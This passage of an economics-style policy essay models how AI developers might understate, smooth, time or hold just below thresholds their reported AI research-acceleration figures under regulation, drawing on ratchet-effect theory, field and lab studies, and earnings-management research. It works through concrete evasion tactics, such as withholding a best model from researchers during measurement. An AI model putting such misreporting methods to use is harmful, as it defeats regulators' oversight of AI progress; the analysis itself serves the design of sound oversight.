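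The same doubt applies to AI reports. Suppose a developer's true figure rises from 1.9 to 2.1 while new legislation raises *k* from 100 to 150. The understatement grows from 0.21 to 0.31, so the reported figure rises from 1.69 to 1.79, only half the true increase. The distortion is worse in the year the rule arrives. If the true figure rises from 1.7 to 1.9 and the developer begins to understate only in the second year, it reports 1.70 and then 1.69, which shows almost no change despite a real speedup. A regulator would be least able to trust the trend just after changing the duties, when it would most want to know their effect.

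A known end date also breaks the constant bias. Suppose the law expires on a fixed date and nothing replaces it. An extra reported point then raises costs only in the years that remain, so the sum has fewer terms:

| Later years in which the report affects duties | Understatement | Report if the true figure is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.90 |

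The developer understates most at the start and tells the truth in the final year. Its reported speedup therefore rises by 0.19, mostly at the end, although its true speedup never changes. Someone who took the reports at face value might conclude that research was suddenly accelerating and argue for renewing the law. If the developer expects that renewal, it will keep understating in the final year because it doesn't expect that year to be the last.

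Impatience also reduces the understatement. At *r* = 1, a cost next year counts half as much as a cost today, and the understatement falls to 0.08. A developer might discount this steeply if it were short of cash, or if it thought the next two years would settle who leads the industry. Such a company would report more candidly even if it were no more honest than others.

A base that can never fall penalizes the developer more than one that moves both ways only if later reports drop below it. If every later report exceeds the base, the base would not have fallen under either rule, and the understatement stays at 0.21. Suppose instead that the developer expects its speedup to be temporary, so that this year's report is the last one above the base, and that the fixed step is zero for simplicity. Whatever this report adds to the base then remains forever instead of fading, so the penalty for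 reporting one point more is λ*k*/*r* = 500, six times as much as before. If the base is 1.5 and the true figure is 1.9, the developer reports exactly 1.5. It has no reason to go lower, because a lower report cannot reduce the base. For the same reason, a developer whose true figure has already fallen below the base, with no prospect of rising above it again, can report honestly, whereas under a two-way rule it would still understate to bring the base down faster.

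### When a high figure pays

Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) questioned whether the ratchet makes managers look weak. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, they studied a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a reward for exceeding it. They showed that such a manager produces below capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners could use the ratchet to make managers reveal how fast average capacity was growing.

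For example, suppose the fixed bonus is 50 roubles, the target is 100 units, and the factory could produce 110. Producing 95 would bring an easier target next year, but the manager would lose the 50 roubles now, so stopping at 100 is more attractive. If the planners then raise the target by 2% every year and the manager keeps reaching it, the planners learn that capacity can support at least that much growth, but they still don't know how much the factory could have produced originally.

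For an AI developer, the counterpart of the fixed bonus is the immediate benefit of a high figure. If each extra reported point earns it *m* in the same year, the understatement becomes

*d* = (*k*λ/(*r* + λ) − *m*) / *h*.

With *m* = 30, the understatement falls from 0.21 to 0.13. With *m* = 100, the developer instead overstates by about 0.04. The conventional prediction therefore holds only if future duties outweigh present gains. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between two companies under the same law. A company about to go public could have a large *m* for a year and a small one afterwards, though investors who know about the coming duties might not reward a high figure at all.

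In one Soviet case, officials overstated their results instead of understating them. In late 1958 Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which would have required national meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Riazan province was to lead. Its party secretary made ambitious promises, Khrushchev praised them in public, and other regions followed. According to Harrison, reported deliveries rose sharply, partly because officials slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted the same meat twice as it moved between provinces, and included deliveries that had not yet happened. The scandal broke in January 1961. The officials had good reason to fear a higher target the next year, but the immediate rewards for reporting a high figure outweighed that risk.

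### Evidence that people hold back

Most of the field evidence concerns real restraint rather than false reports.

The most detailed measurements come from CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, used a reorganisation of its sales force in August 2016. Until then, supervisors in some divisions set their salespeople's monthly goals as they saw fit, and some raised goals after good months much more than others did. Afterwards everyone came under one published formula:

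goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

If a salesperson sells 100 extra cases in one month, the formula raises their goals by 25, 15 and 10 cases in the next three months and by 50 a year later. These increases total 100 cases, so over a year the formula adds all of the extra sales to the salesperson's goals. The increases under Weitzman's rule also add up to one unit for each extra unit produced, but they are spread differently over time.

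People whose supervisors had ratcheted hard now faced less ratcheting, and people with lenient supervisors faced more. Bojilov and colleagues compared how sales changed across these groups. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. They estimate that eliminating ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39%, but regard this as an upper bound because a firm would have to make a believable promise never to use past sales again.

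Going from no ratcheting to some had twice the effect of going from average to high levels. In the reporting formula, too, the first increase has the larger effect. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 creates an understatement of 0.18, and raising it again to 0.5 adds only 0.03. Salespeople also responded as soon as the rule changed, and those with more education responded no differently from the rest. A company with lawyers and a policy department can surely work out how to respond as quickly as experienced sales staff did.

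More than 500,000 daily records under the new formula suggest how salespeople held back. Compared with days when a salesperson had reached less than 80% of the monthly goal, sales were 11.8% lower at 90 to 100% of the goal and 27% lower beyond 120%. The drop beyond 120% may have another cause, since the firm's commission curve flattened out and stopped at 125%. But this flattening cannot easily explain the slowdown just before the goal, where an S-shaped curve should still be steep. A 2017 union document that described the goal-setting practices as a "brake on sales" also supports the ratchet explanation.

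An earlier experiment at the same firm suggests a risk in using metrics that cover only part of the work. The researchers raised goals for one product category and lowered them for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet shifted their effort to the category where effort now paid more, while those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly shifted their effort away from it.

Schools provide a test of the prediction about end dates. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, studied North Carolina, where schools could earn bonuses if their pupils' scores grew enough from the previous year, so high scores one year made the next year's target harder. A school that ends at fifth grade is not judged on whether its fifth-graders improve the following year, but a school that continues to eighth grade is. Macartney compared schools with different grade ranges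 and found that they distorted their teaching less when they had fewer years left to influence the same pupils. This matches the table above, where understatement shrinks as fewer years remain. Researchers had to infer reduced effort from test scores because they could not observe each teacher's contribution directly.

Randomized experiments gave similar results on a smaller scale. Bojilov and colleagues cite experiments by Bellemare and Shearer with tree planters, some of whom learned that their pay per tree would fall after a few days if their earnings were "too high". Those planters cut their effort by around 20%.

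Company managers can keep their results from looking unusual without doing less work. *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices* (Leone and Rock, 2002) examined whether managers whose budgets ratchet respond through accruals, the accounting entries that let them shift profit from one year to another. This is a closer parallel to AI reports than reduced effort is, because the developer also chooses how to record work that has already happened.

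A rising target does not prove that anyone is holding back. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used a dynamic model to show that the usual tests can detect a ratchet effect where there is none. They proposed asking managers how hard their targets felt. In nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, companies raised targets after good results, but managers who had done well found their new targets easier, presumably because their capacity had grown by more than the target had. The same could happen to an AI developer. If its revenue doubles while its duties grow by half, the duties are a smaller burden than before, and a regulator would be wrong to infer from the increase in duties alone that the developer has a motive to underreport.

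Farm leases produced the least evidence of a ratchet. Landowners on the Great Plains rent out land either for a fixed cash sum or for a share of the crop, and a landowner who sees a large harvest might ask for better terms next time. Allen and Lueck (1999), in *Searching for Ratchet Effects in Agricultural Contracts*, found limited evidence of this within crop-share contracts and no evidence that it affected the choice between the two types of lease. Bojilov and colleagues suggest competition as a reason, since a farmer whose landowner asks for more after a good harvest can rent from someone else. CCU's sales staff had fewer alternatives because their employer dominated its industry.

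An AI developer has few regulators and cannot easily move to another one as a farmer moves to another landowner, so it has little protection from a ratcheting obligation base. But it also has many rivals, and the leading companies are only months apart. A developer that slowed its research by anything like the 19% measured in Chile could lose its position within a year or two, whereas it could understate its reported figure without falling behind. The estimates from salespeople and tree planters therefore probably overstate how far AI developers would slow down, and they give no upper limit on how far developers would understate their figures.

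## Why early reports reveal little when the regulator cannot bind itself

In the adaptation of Weitzman's model, the regulator applies the same formula every year, whatever it learns about the developer. If every developer responds by reporting 0.21 below its best estimate, the regulator can easily correct for this by adding 0.21 to each report. But a regulator that does this is no longer following the formula, and developers will expect it to act on anything else their reports reveal.

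Economists model this freedom as a game in which the regulator sets each year's terms based on its latest beliefs about the developer, and the developer expects this from the start.

The regulator would often do better to promise in advance how it will use the reports. Laffont and Tirole assume that it cannot, and their simplest reason is that one administration cannot bind the next. Freixas and colleagues add that long-term plans are expensive to design and that planners keep receiving new information, so a complete promise would have to cover everything they might learn. New information is probably the hardest of these problems for AI, because a promise written for one generation of models must still work for the next. Laffont and Tirole also note that a regulator that may soon be replaced probably cares less about the future, and so is less willing to pay now for information that its successor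 will use.

### Productive factories that copy unproductive ones

Freixas and colleagues study a planner and a factory over two years. The factory is either productive or unproductive, and only the factory knows which. Each year the planner offers a lump sum and a bonus per unit of output, and tries to pay no more than it must to keep the factory running.

An unproductive factory never earns more than its costs in the second year, whatever it did in the first, so it produces the amount that suits it best at the current bonus. If a productive factory also produces its own best output, the planner learns that it is productive and leaves it no surplus in the second year. It can instead produce exactly what an unproductive factory would, giving up some bonus now to keep a surplus later.

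That later surplus depends on what the planner believes about factories with low output. It is largest when the planner is sure they are all unproductive, and it shrinks as the planner grows more suspicious that some are hiding. If hiding costs more than the largest surplus, all productive factories reveal themselves. If hiding costs less than the surplus that remains when every productive factory hides, they all hide. Between these limits, productive factories hide some of the time.

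The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-year bonus, since a factory loses the bonus on every unit it holds back. But the bonus may have to be very large. Freixas and colleagues work through a case with quadratic production costs. If a productive factory makes twice as much as an unproductive one at the same bonus, and the discount factor is 0.9, full separation takes a first-year bonus 1.34 times what a unit is worth to the planner (after allowing for the cost of raising the money). If the productive factory makes only 10% more, the bonus has to be 3.15 times that value. Similar factories are harder to tell apart because halving the gap between them halves the surplus from hiding but cuts the cost of hiding to about a quarter.

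A harsher method is for the planner to offer first-year terms so poor that an unproductive factory shuts down. A productive factory can then hide its productivity only by shutting down too. Freixas and colleagues show that this is sometimes the planner's best policy, even when the planner would want both factories working if there were only one year.

### A fast developer and a slow one

The same reasoning applies to reports, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers are either fast or slow, and each reports a high or a low acceleration figure this year. Next year the regulator imposes either heavy duties, which cost a developer 100, or light ones, which cost 20. The discount factor is 0.9. Looking fast brings no reward, so slow developers always report truthfully. A fast developer that reports a low figure risks a penalty. It considers the expected penalty, which is the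 size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 360 counts as 36.

If the regulator takes reports at face value, a false low report saves a fast developer 80 next year, which is worth 72 today. The developer will be candid only if the expected penalty is above 72. If one report settles the duties for three years, the saving is

80 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 195,

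and the expected penalty has to exceed that. If the duties last forever, the figure is 720. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the actual fine would have to be ten times as large in each case, which may be more than any regulator can impose.

Now suppose the expected penalty is only 36, the report affects one later year, and 40% of developers are fast. The regulator prefers heavy duties for a low reporter if it thinks the chance that the developer is fast is above 25%, and light duties if it thinks the chance is lower. (This would be so if leaving a fast developer on light duties did three times as much harm as wrongly burdening a slow one.)

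Under these conditions, neither universal honesty nor universal lying can last. If all fast developers told the truth, every low report would come from a slow developer, and the regulator would respond with light duties. A fast developer could then save 72 by lying and lose only 36 to the penalty. If every developer reported a low figure, 40% of them would be fast, so the regulator would impose heavy duties on all of them, and fast developers would incur the penalty for lying without saving anything.

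The outcome can be stable when half the fast developers lie. Out of 100 developers, 20 then send high reports and 80 send low ones. Of those 80, 20 are fast, which is the 25% at which the regulator is indifferent. It imposes heavy duties on half the low reporters, which halves the expected saving from a lie to 36. That equals the expected penalty, so fast developers have no reason to prefer either report.

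| | High report, heavy duties | Low report, heavy duties | Low report, light duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast developers (40) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow developers (60) | 0 | 30 | 30 |

All 60 slow developers told the truth, but 30 of them face heavy duties anyway because the regulator can't distinguish them from the fast developers that lied. This raises the expected cost of each slow developer's duties next year from 20 to 60. The fast developers gain nothing from being able to lie, since they expect to lose 90 in today's money whichever report they send.

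A real regulator would not toss a coin, but developers would make the same calculation if they thought next year's officials were equally likely to be strict or lenient. In the model of Freixas and colleagues, the planner does not need to randomise, because it can adjust the bonus smoothly as its suspicion grows. If an AI regulator had an intermediate set of duties costing 60, it could impose them on every developer that files a low report, and fast developers would face the same choice.

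In this example, raising the expected penalty from 36 to 54 does not reduce the number of liars, because half the fast developers must still lie for the regulator to remain indifferent. It does help the slow developers, who face heavy duties a quarter of the time instead of half. The remaining liars become honest only when the penalty passes 72. A more cautious regulator gets more honest reports at the same penalty. If it would impose heavy duties whenever the chance of a fast developer was above 10%, only one fast developer in six would lie.

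The share of fast developers also matters. If only 20% were fast, the regulator would give light duties to developers that reported low, even if it knew that every fast developer was among them. With a penalty of 36, all the fast developers would report low, and the regulator would learn nothing from the reports. If 60% were fast, 78% of the fast developers would report truthfully. Reports are therefore least informative while rapid acceleration is still rare, which is when a regulator would most want early warning.

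### When speeds can take any value

Laffont and Tirole's model allows any degree of efficiency within a range, which fits real developers better than a model with only two types. A firm is asked to carry out a project in each of two years and can walk away in either. The project's cost equals the firm's inherent cost minus the effort its manager puts into saving money. The regulator reimburses the final cost and pays something on top, but it cannot tell whether a low cost reflects an efficient firm or a hard-working manager. If it knew the inherent cost exactly, it would pay just enough to compensate the manager for the effort, and the firm would gain nothing.

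Suppose some first-year payment scheme revealed every firm's inherent cost, and two firms had inherent costs of 10.0 and 10.1. If the lower-cost firm copies the other's first-year result, the regulator will set its terms for next year as if its inherent cost were 10.1. The firm can then meet those terms with 0.1 less effort. At the efficient level, a unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the saving is worth 0.1 next year, or 0.09 today after discounting.

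To stop the lower-cost firm from copying its neighbour, the regulator has to make the firm's own first-year result about 0.09 more attractive to it than the neighbour's. But the two firms are so similar that they find almost the same offers attractive, so the higher-cost firm will now copy the lower-cost one, collect the extra payment and quit before the regulator can hold it to terms that are too tough for it.

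Laffont and Tirole's proof turns this into two conditions that contradict each other. Let *g* be the rate at which a firm's first-year payoff changes as it copies slightly dearer firms. The firm will refrain from copying a cheaper neighbour only if

*g* ≥ 0,

and from copying a dearer one only if

*g* + δ ≤ 0.

No value of *g* satisfies both when δ is positive. Larger payments do not help, because the conflict arises under any first-year scheme. With a limited number of types, separation may be possible, but the first-year costs of separating them grow without bound as the types become more closely spaced.

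The first of these conditions depends on the firm's freedom to quit. If the firm could not quit, appearing to have lower costs than it does would hurt it next year as much as appearing to have higher costs would help it, and *g* = −δ would satisfy both requirements. Laffont and Tirole make this comparison with standard signalling models, in which full separation is possible.

An AI developer cannot quit as easily as their firm, and one that has to stay may send reports that are false but readable. Suppose, as before, that a report that misses the truth by *d* costs it (400/2)*d*², and that each point of acceleration the regulator infers adds 100 to next year's duties. Every developer then understates by

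0.9 × 100 / 400 = 0.225,

and the regulator adds 0.225 back. Nobody is fooled, but nobody can afford to stop either, because a developer that truthfully reported 1.9 would look like one at about 2.13.

This correction works only if the regulator knows what penalty each developer expects for a false report. Suppose some developers have loyal staff and good lawyers, so their expected penalty is half as large and they understate by about 0.45. A report of 1.6 could then come from a developer at 1.83 who faces the full penalty or from one at 2.05 who faces half. If the threshold is 2, the regulator would not know which rules should apply.

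Laffont and Tirole also find that nearly all the information is lost when the range of possible efficiency is narrow. In a version with quadratic effort costs, they consider outcomes in which firms sort themselves into groups, each with its own first-year cost. These costs must be at least δ/α apart, where α measures how quickly extra effort becomes harder. With δ = 0.9 and α = 1, the minimum gap is 0.9. If inherent costs only run from 10.0 to 10.2, a gap that large would push some firms into far too much or far too little effort, so the regulator would do better to set a single target for everyone. Schemes in which some firms randomise between two targets might conceivably beat the single target, but even then, firms from nearly opposite ends of the range can choose the same cost.

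The leading AI developers are so close together that a regulator trying to rank them would probably be in this narrow case. It might learn from early reports that a developer belonged in a broad band, such as well below or well above double speed, but the reports would probably be much less useful for distinguishing a speedup of 1.8 times from one of 2.1 times.

### Developers that do not know their own speed

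All these models assume that the agent knows its own type exactly, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that a developer may not know its true acceleration figure. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar 2014) shows that the ratchet effect survives without that assumption. In its model, an employer and a worker start out equally unsure how hard a new job is, and both learn from the results. If the worker secretly puts in less effort, the results are worse and the employer concludes that the job is hard. The worker, who knows the real reason, can expect better terms next time than the job's difficulty warrants. If the employer instead comes to think the job is easier than it is, the worker can quit.

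A reward for good results that is steep enough to stop the slacking also tempts the worker to overwork now, collect the money and leave if next year's terms are too demanding. Bhaskar finds that no first-period contract can make the worker reliably choose an intermediate level of effort. The problem disappears if the worker's other options are uncertain and private, because a small change in terms then no longer makes every worker switch from staying to leaving.

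The equivalent for a developer is private knowledge of what it did. It may not know whether its true figure is 1.6 or 2.2, but it knows that it kept its best model from half its researchers during the measurement period. A regulator that doesn't know this will treat a low reported figure as stronger evidence of a low true figure than it is.

### Why longer relationships can make matters worse

A regulator may not learn the truth even if it deals with the same developer for many years. In two-period models, some information does come out gradually. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a firm and a worker who may stay together forever, where the firm can offer only one-period contracts. The worker's production costs are either low or high. When both sides are impatient, the firm can find out which within a limited number of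 periods. When they are patient, it can't do so while keeping both types of worker.

For example, suppose a full-quality product costs the high-cost worker 10 more to make than it costs the low-cost worker, and a half-quality one costs 5 more. Suppose too that once the firm has identified a high-cost worker, it asks for half quality and pays just enough to cover the cost. A low-cost worker who passes as high-cost then gains 5 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 45 today, so the firm would have to offer at least 45 extra at the start for a low-cost worker to choose honestly. But a high-cost worker could take that offer, make one full-quality product at an extra cost of 10, keep the remaining 35 and quit. Gerardi and Maestri call this the "take the money and run" strategy.

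With a discount factor of 0.5, the later gains are worth only 5. A bonus between 5 and 10 would then satisfy the low-cost worker without attracting the other. In general, the firm cannot fully separate the two types while employing both once the discount factor exceeds

1 / (1 + *q*),

where *q* is the efficient quality for a high-cost worker on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example the limit is two thirds.

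As both sides become very patient, only two outcomes remain. The firm either offers a contract that both types accept and never learns which type the worker is, or offers one that only a low-cost worker will accept, and a high-cost worker leaves almost at once. The firm chooses between them based on how likely it initially thinks the worker is to be low-cost. If a low-cost worker would bring it a profit of 50 per period and a high-cost worker 30, it prefers the second contract when that probability is above 60%.

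Driving out the weaker type makes little sense for an AI regulator, because it would have to impose heavy duties on everyone and let the slow developers, who need those duties least, drop out. That leaves permanent pooling as the more likely prediction when the developer is patient and the regulator cannot commit. But this prediction depends on Gerardi and Maestri's assumption that the relationship ends if the worker rejects every offer. When they allow rehiring, many other outcomes become possible, and in some of them the firm does almost as well as it would with full commitment. Regulators and developers usually go on dealing with each other after a disagreement, so the pooling prediction may not apply to them.

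If a regulator paid for high reports, slow developers could still take the money and run. In the two-type example, a reward of 36 on top of the expected penalty of 36 would be just enough to make fast developers candid. A slow developer that planned to give up frontier work within the year could file a high report, collect the same 36, and leave before the heavy duties began. A slow developer that planned to stay would not do this, because the heavy duties would cost it an extra 72.

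### What a binding promise would be worth

If Laffont and Tirole's regulator could commit, it would offer the same payment scheme in both years and ignore what it learned in the first. Freixas and colleagues explain that the ability to commit never hurts a planner, because the planner could always commit to doing what it would have done anyway.

In the two-type example, suppose the regulator makes a binding promise that duties after a high report will cost 50 instead of 100. Light duties still cost 20. A lie now saves a fast developer only

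0.9 × (50 − 20) = 27.

The existing expected penalty of 36 is enough to make every fast developer report truthfully, so the regulator can safely give light duties to every developer that files a low report. In today's money, the expected cost falls from 90 to 45 for a fast developer and from 54 to 18 for a slow one.

The drawback is weaker duties on the fast developers, 30 of whose 40 members would have faced heavy duties without the promise. If a wrongly burdened slow developer counts as a loss of 1 and a fast developer on light duties as a loss of 3, as assumed earlier, the mixed outcome has a total loss of 60, from 30 of the former and 10 of the latter. Under the promise, all 40 fast developers have intermediate duties, so the total is lower if each accounts for a loss of less than 1.5. The promise is therefore better only if the duties costing 50 provide more than half of the extra protection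 that heavy duties would, for three eighths of the extra cost. This requires the cheapest measures to be among the most effective.

If developers expect the regulator to break its promise once it has their reports, the penalty needed to keep them honest goes back up to 72. But the promise does not have to be perfectly credible. If developers think there is an 80% chance that the regulator will keep it, they expect duties after a high report to cost 60, and a lie saves them 36, which equals the penalty. Below 80%, some of them will start lying again. A law that fixed the duties for several years could give the regulator some of that credibility.

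### Laboratory tests

In these models, people have to work out what others will infer from their choices, which is difficult. Experiments suggest that many people do, but that it takes them time.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had students and managers in China play a game between planners and firms. The managers had dealt with this situation in their jobs. The experimenters also varied the stakes and the wording, which referred openly to planners and managers in some sessions and was neutral in others. Play moved towards pooling in all the treatments, but only gradually and never completely. Raising the stakes fivefold made people play more strategically from the start. The realistic wording made managers more strategic but had very little effect on students, which suggests that the managers were drawing on experience at work.

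In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) used an even simpler game to test whether competition weakens the ratchet. They ran nine sessions with 159 participants from engineering and business schools in France. Firms owned a food stand and rented it to workers, a third of whom were highly skilled. A computer played the less skilled workers, whose best choices were obvious. In the first stage the rent was 15, and a skilled worker chose between high and low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's skill, and then set a rent of 30 or 66 for a second stage that lasted twice as long.

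A skilled worker who produced a high output earned 35 in the first stage and, if the firm responded with the higher rent, 34 in the second, for a total of 69. A skilled worker who produced a low output earned 22.5 in the first stage but could earn 70 in the second if the firm set the lower rent, for a total of 92.5. Hiding their skill therefore reduced the worker's earnings by 12.5 in the first stage and could raise them by 36 in the second.

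Participants first played five rounds with no second stage. In the sessions without competition, skilled workers chose high output 93% of the time in these rounds. Participants then played 20 rounds of the full game, with new partners each round. In some sessions each worker could choose between two firms, and in others each firm could choose between two workers.

| Market | Skilled workers who hid | Higher rent after high output | Higher rent after low output |
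|---|---|---|---|
| One firm per worker | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms per worker | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Two workers per firm | 12% | 94% | 46% |

Without competition, most skilled workers hid their skill, which was sensible given how the firms behaved. The firms mostly acted sensibly too. Less skilled workers always refused the higher rent of 66, so it would have paid off only if skilled workers had accounted for more than 45% of the low outputs that firms saw. Their actual share was about 23%. This matches the version of the developer example in which only 20% of developers are fast and the regulator gives low reporters the benefit of the doubt.

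Competition nearly eliminated hiding in both markets, for different reasons. With two firms to choose from, a skilled worker could reveal their ability and leave if the firm raised the rent. Of the 54 workers whose first firm raised it, 51 left. With two workers per firm, a worker who hid their ability risked losing the stand. Firms replaced 37% of the workers who had produced a low output and only 9% of those who had produced a high one.

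A developer reporting to a single national regulator is closest to the case without competition. If regulators competed, the developer might report more candidly, because it could move if one of them raised its duties, but it could also move to escape duties it ought to have. The market with surplus workers resembles a contest for government contracts. A developer that looked slow might lose the work, so it would have a reason to report a high figure even if it expected heavier duties to follow.

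The 61% figure does not predict how many developers would hide, because the participants were students who played for a few euros and knew the exact payoffs. Fréchette reviewed experiments with different groups of participants and found that treatments usually have effects in the same direction across groups, and that the differences are almost entirely in size. Chaudhuri found little ratcheting in an earlier experiment. Charness and colleagues write that most of his participants revealed their type even when this hurt them, and that those playing the principal often failed to take advantage. They suggest that his game may have been too complicated and abstract for people to learn.

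Learning mattered in their own experiment too. Charness and colleagues (2008) show in an earlier version of the paper that hiding rose from 48% in the first five rounds to more than 60% in later ones. Four of the 14 skilled workers in the sessions without competition produced a high output every time and seemed never to see the benefit of hiding. Companies may need less practice. But if developers learn as these participants did, their first reports under a new rule will be more candid than later ones, and a regulator that judged their honesty by the first year would trust them too much.

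## How reports are smoothed, held below thresholds and timed

Under the planning formula, a developer understates every report by the same amount, because each additional reported point hurts the developer equally. Few real rules work this way. If a sudden rise hurts the developer more than a gradual one, or if the consequences depend on a single threshold, the developer gains by distorting particular reports, sometimes by overstating one.

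### One true series under two rules

Suppose a new model is unusually good at research, and a developer's true acceleration figure jumps from 1.6 to 2.1 between its second and third reports. The table shows what the developer might report under two invented rules.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported if large rises cost disproportionately more | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
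| Reported if duties begin at 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Under the first rule, the developer incurs a penalty of 100 times the square of each rise in the reported figure. A regulator might create such a rule unintentionally if a small rise means some extra paperwork but a large one brings in auditors and delays the next training run. An honest developer would incur a total penalty of 32 over the six reports, 25 of it from the single jump. Five equal rises of 0.2 would bring a total penalty of only 20.

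This smoothing makes the second report too high and the next three too low. The developer can raise the second report only if it foresees the jump, which it may well do, since it has the new model before anyone else. If the jump surprises the developer, it can still report 1.6 truthfully and spread the remaining 0.9 over the next four reports, for a total cost of about 21.

Smoothed reports eventually reach the true level, unlike reports that always understate it by the same amount. But smoothing hides jumps, which a regulator watching for self-reinforcing progress needs to know about.

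Smoothing lowers the total penalty here because the penalty for each rise grows with the square of its size. If the penalty were proportional to the rise, the small steps would add up to the same total as the uneven ones. If every rise carried a flat penalty of 10, the developer would instead hold its figure still for as long as it could and then report one large rise.

Under the second rule, all that matters is whether the figure is below 2. This example assumes that the developer can shade its figure by up to 15% before its own staff would object. It therefore reports 1.95 in its third and fourth reports, which takes shading of 7% and 11%. An excess of reports just on the more favorable side of a threshold is called bunching. Staying below 2 in the fifth report would take shading of about 17%, so the developer has to cross the threshold. It then has no reason to shade the figure at all,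 and it reports the full 2.4.

The reported figure therefore rises by 0.45 in one period, while the true figure rose by 0.2. Someone who trusted the reported figures would date the big acceleration to the fifth report, two reports too late. The fifth figure could even be too high if investors reward speed, because that reward is now the only incentive left.

How far above the threshold a developer will hide depends on the penalty for a false report. With the penalty used earlier, a miss of *d* costs 200*d*². If crossing costs 8 before the next report is due, hiding pays as long as

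200*d*² < 8, or *d* < 0.2.

Every developer with a true figure between 2.0 and 2.2 then reports just under 2. Developers below 2 or above 2.2 report truthfully. If crossing costs 32, the underreporting range extends to 2.4. Bunching should therefore produce an excess of reports just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

### Piles and holes in company accounts

Accounting researchers have looked for the same patterns in reported profits, where companies usually want to be above a threshold instead of below it. If that threshold is zero, there should be unusually many results just above it and unusually few just below.

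In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) examined American public companies from 1976 to 1994. They found far fewer small losses, and more small profits, than a smooth distribution would contain. They estimated that 30 to 44% of companies that would have had a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit, and that 8 to 12% of those that would have had a small year-on-year decline managed their earnings to report an increase.

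Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, found similar patterns in quarterly data at three thresholds: zero profit, earnings a year earlier, and analysts' forecasts. The zero-profit threshold was the strongest. Companies that had only just cleared a threshold tended to do worse afterwards than comparable ones, as they would if they had moved profit from later periods. In the paper's model, the threshold rule also produces a ratchet effect, because a manager whose company is far above the threshold holds profits down, partly to avoid setting a level that will be hard to match the next year.

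Some researchers dispute that the hole in the distribution shows manipulation. Studies usually divide earnings by the company's market value to compare large and small firms. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, pointed out that investors price loss-making companies differently from profitable ones, so the division itself can push small losses away from zero. The way researchers select companies can also remove more of them from one side of zero than from the other. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007) argued that taxes may contribute too, because they pull small profits towards zero more than they do small losses. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, looked for the accounting adjustments that manipulation would require, but could not confirm that companies with small profits had used them more than companies with small losses.

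Burgstahler and Chuk replied in 2015 that scaling and selection do not explain the hole. The same year, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported that it had disappeared after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on financial reporting. Dividing by market value is a poor explanation for that timing, because the arithmetic did not change. Some of the hole was probably manipulation, but the 30 to 44% estimate assumes that all of it was.

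Fudenberg and Tirole's *A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents* (1995) explains smoothing without assuming squared costs. In its model, a manager wants to keep a comfortable job, and the owners judge the manager mostly on recent results because older ones are less useful for predicting the future. The manager saves some profit for later in a good year, when the job is safe, and borrows from future profit in a bad year to keep the job.

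A developer that fears looking too fast is in the opposite position. In a quiet period it is in no danger of intervention, so it can report slightly more than the truth to make the next jump look smaller. The theory requires only that regulators react most strongly to the latest report, which they probably do.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 American financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 78% said they would sacrifice some economic value to smooth earnings. An AI developer could likewise smooth its reports by spreading out its real progress, for example by giving a new model to one research team at a time.

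No one can run the accountants' test on AI developers, because a handful of companies reporting a few times a year produce too few figures to form a distribution. But growth rates provide another test. If a developer's true figure grows 5% a month, it passes from 1.8 to 2 in just over two months, and honest quarterly reports rise by about 16% each time. Two reports in a row between 1.8 and 2 would need an explanation, which might be a real slowdown or a benchmark that has stopped registering progress.

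### Ambulances that arrived within eight minutes

Targets for English hospitals and ambulances are closer to the AI case because the organisations measured themselves and could influence what counted. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) distinguishes ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion, and most of its evidence is about the last two.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. The services also decided which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share classified that way ranged from under 10% in some places to over 50% in others.

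Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The clock started only when a patient came in, so some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but a survey of patients put the figure at 77%.

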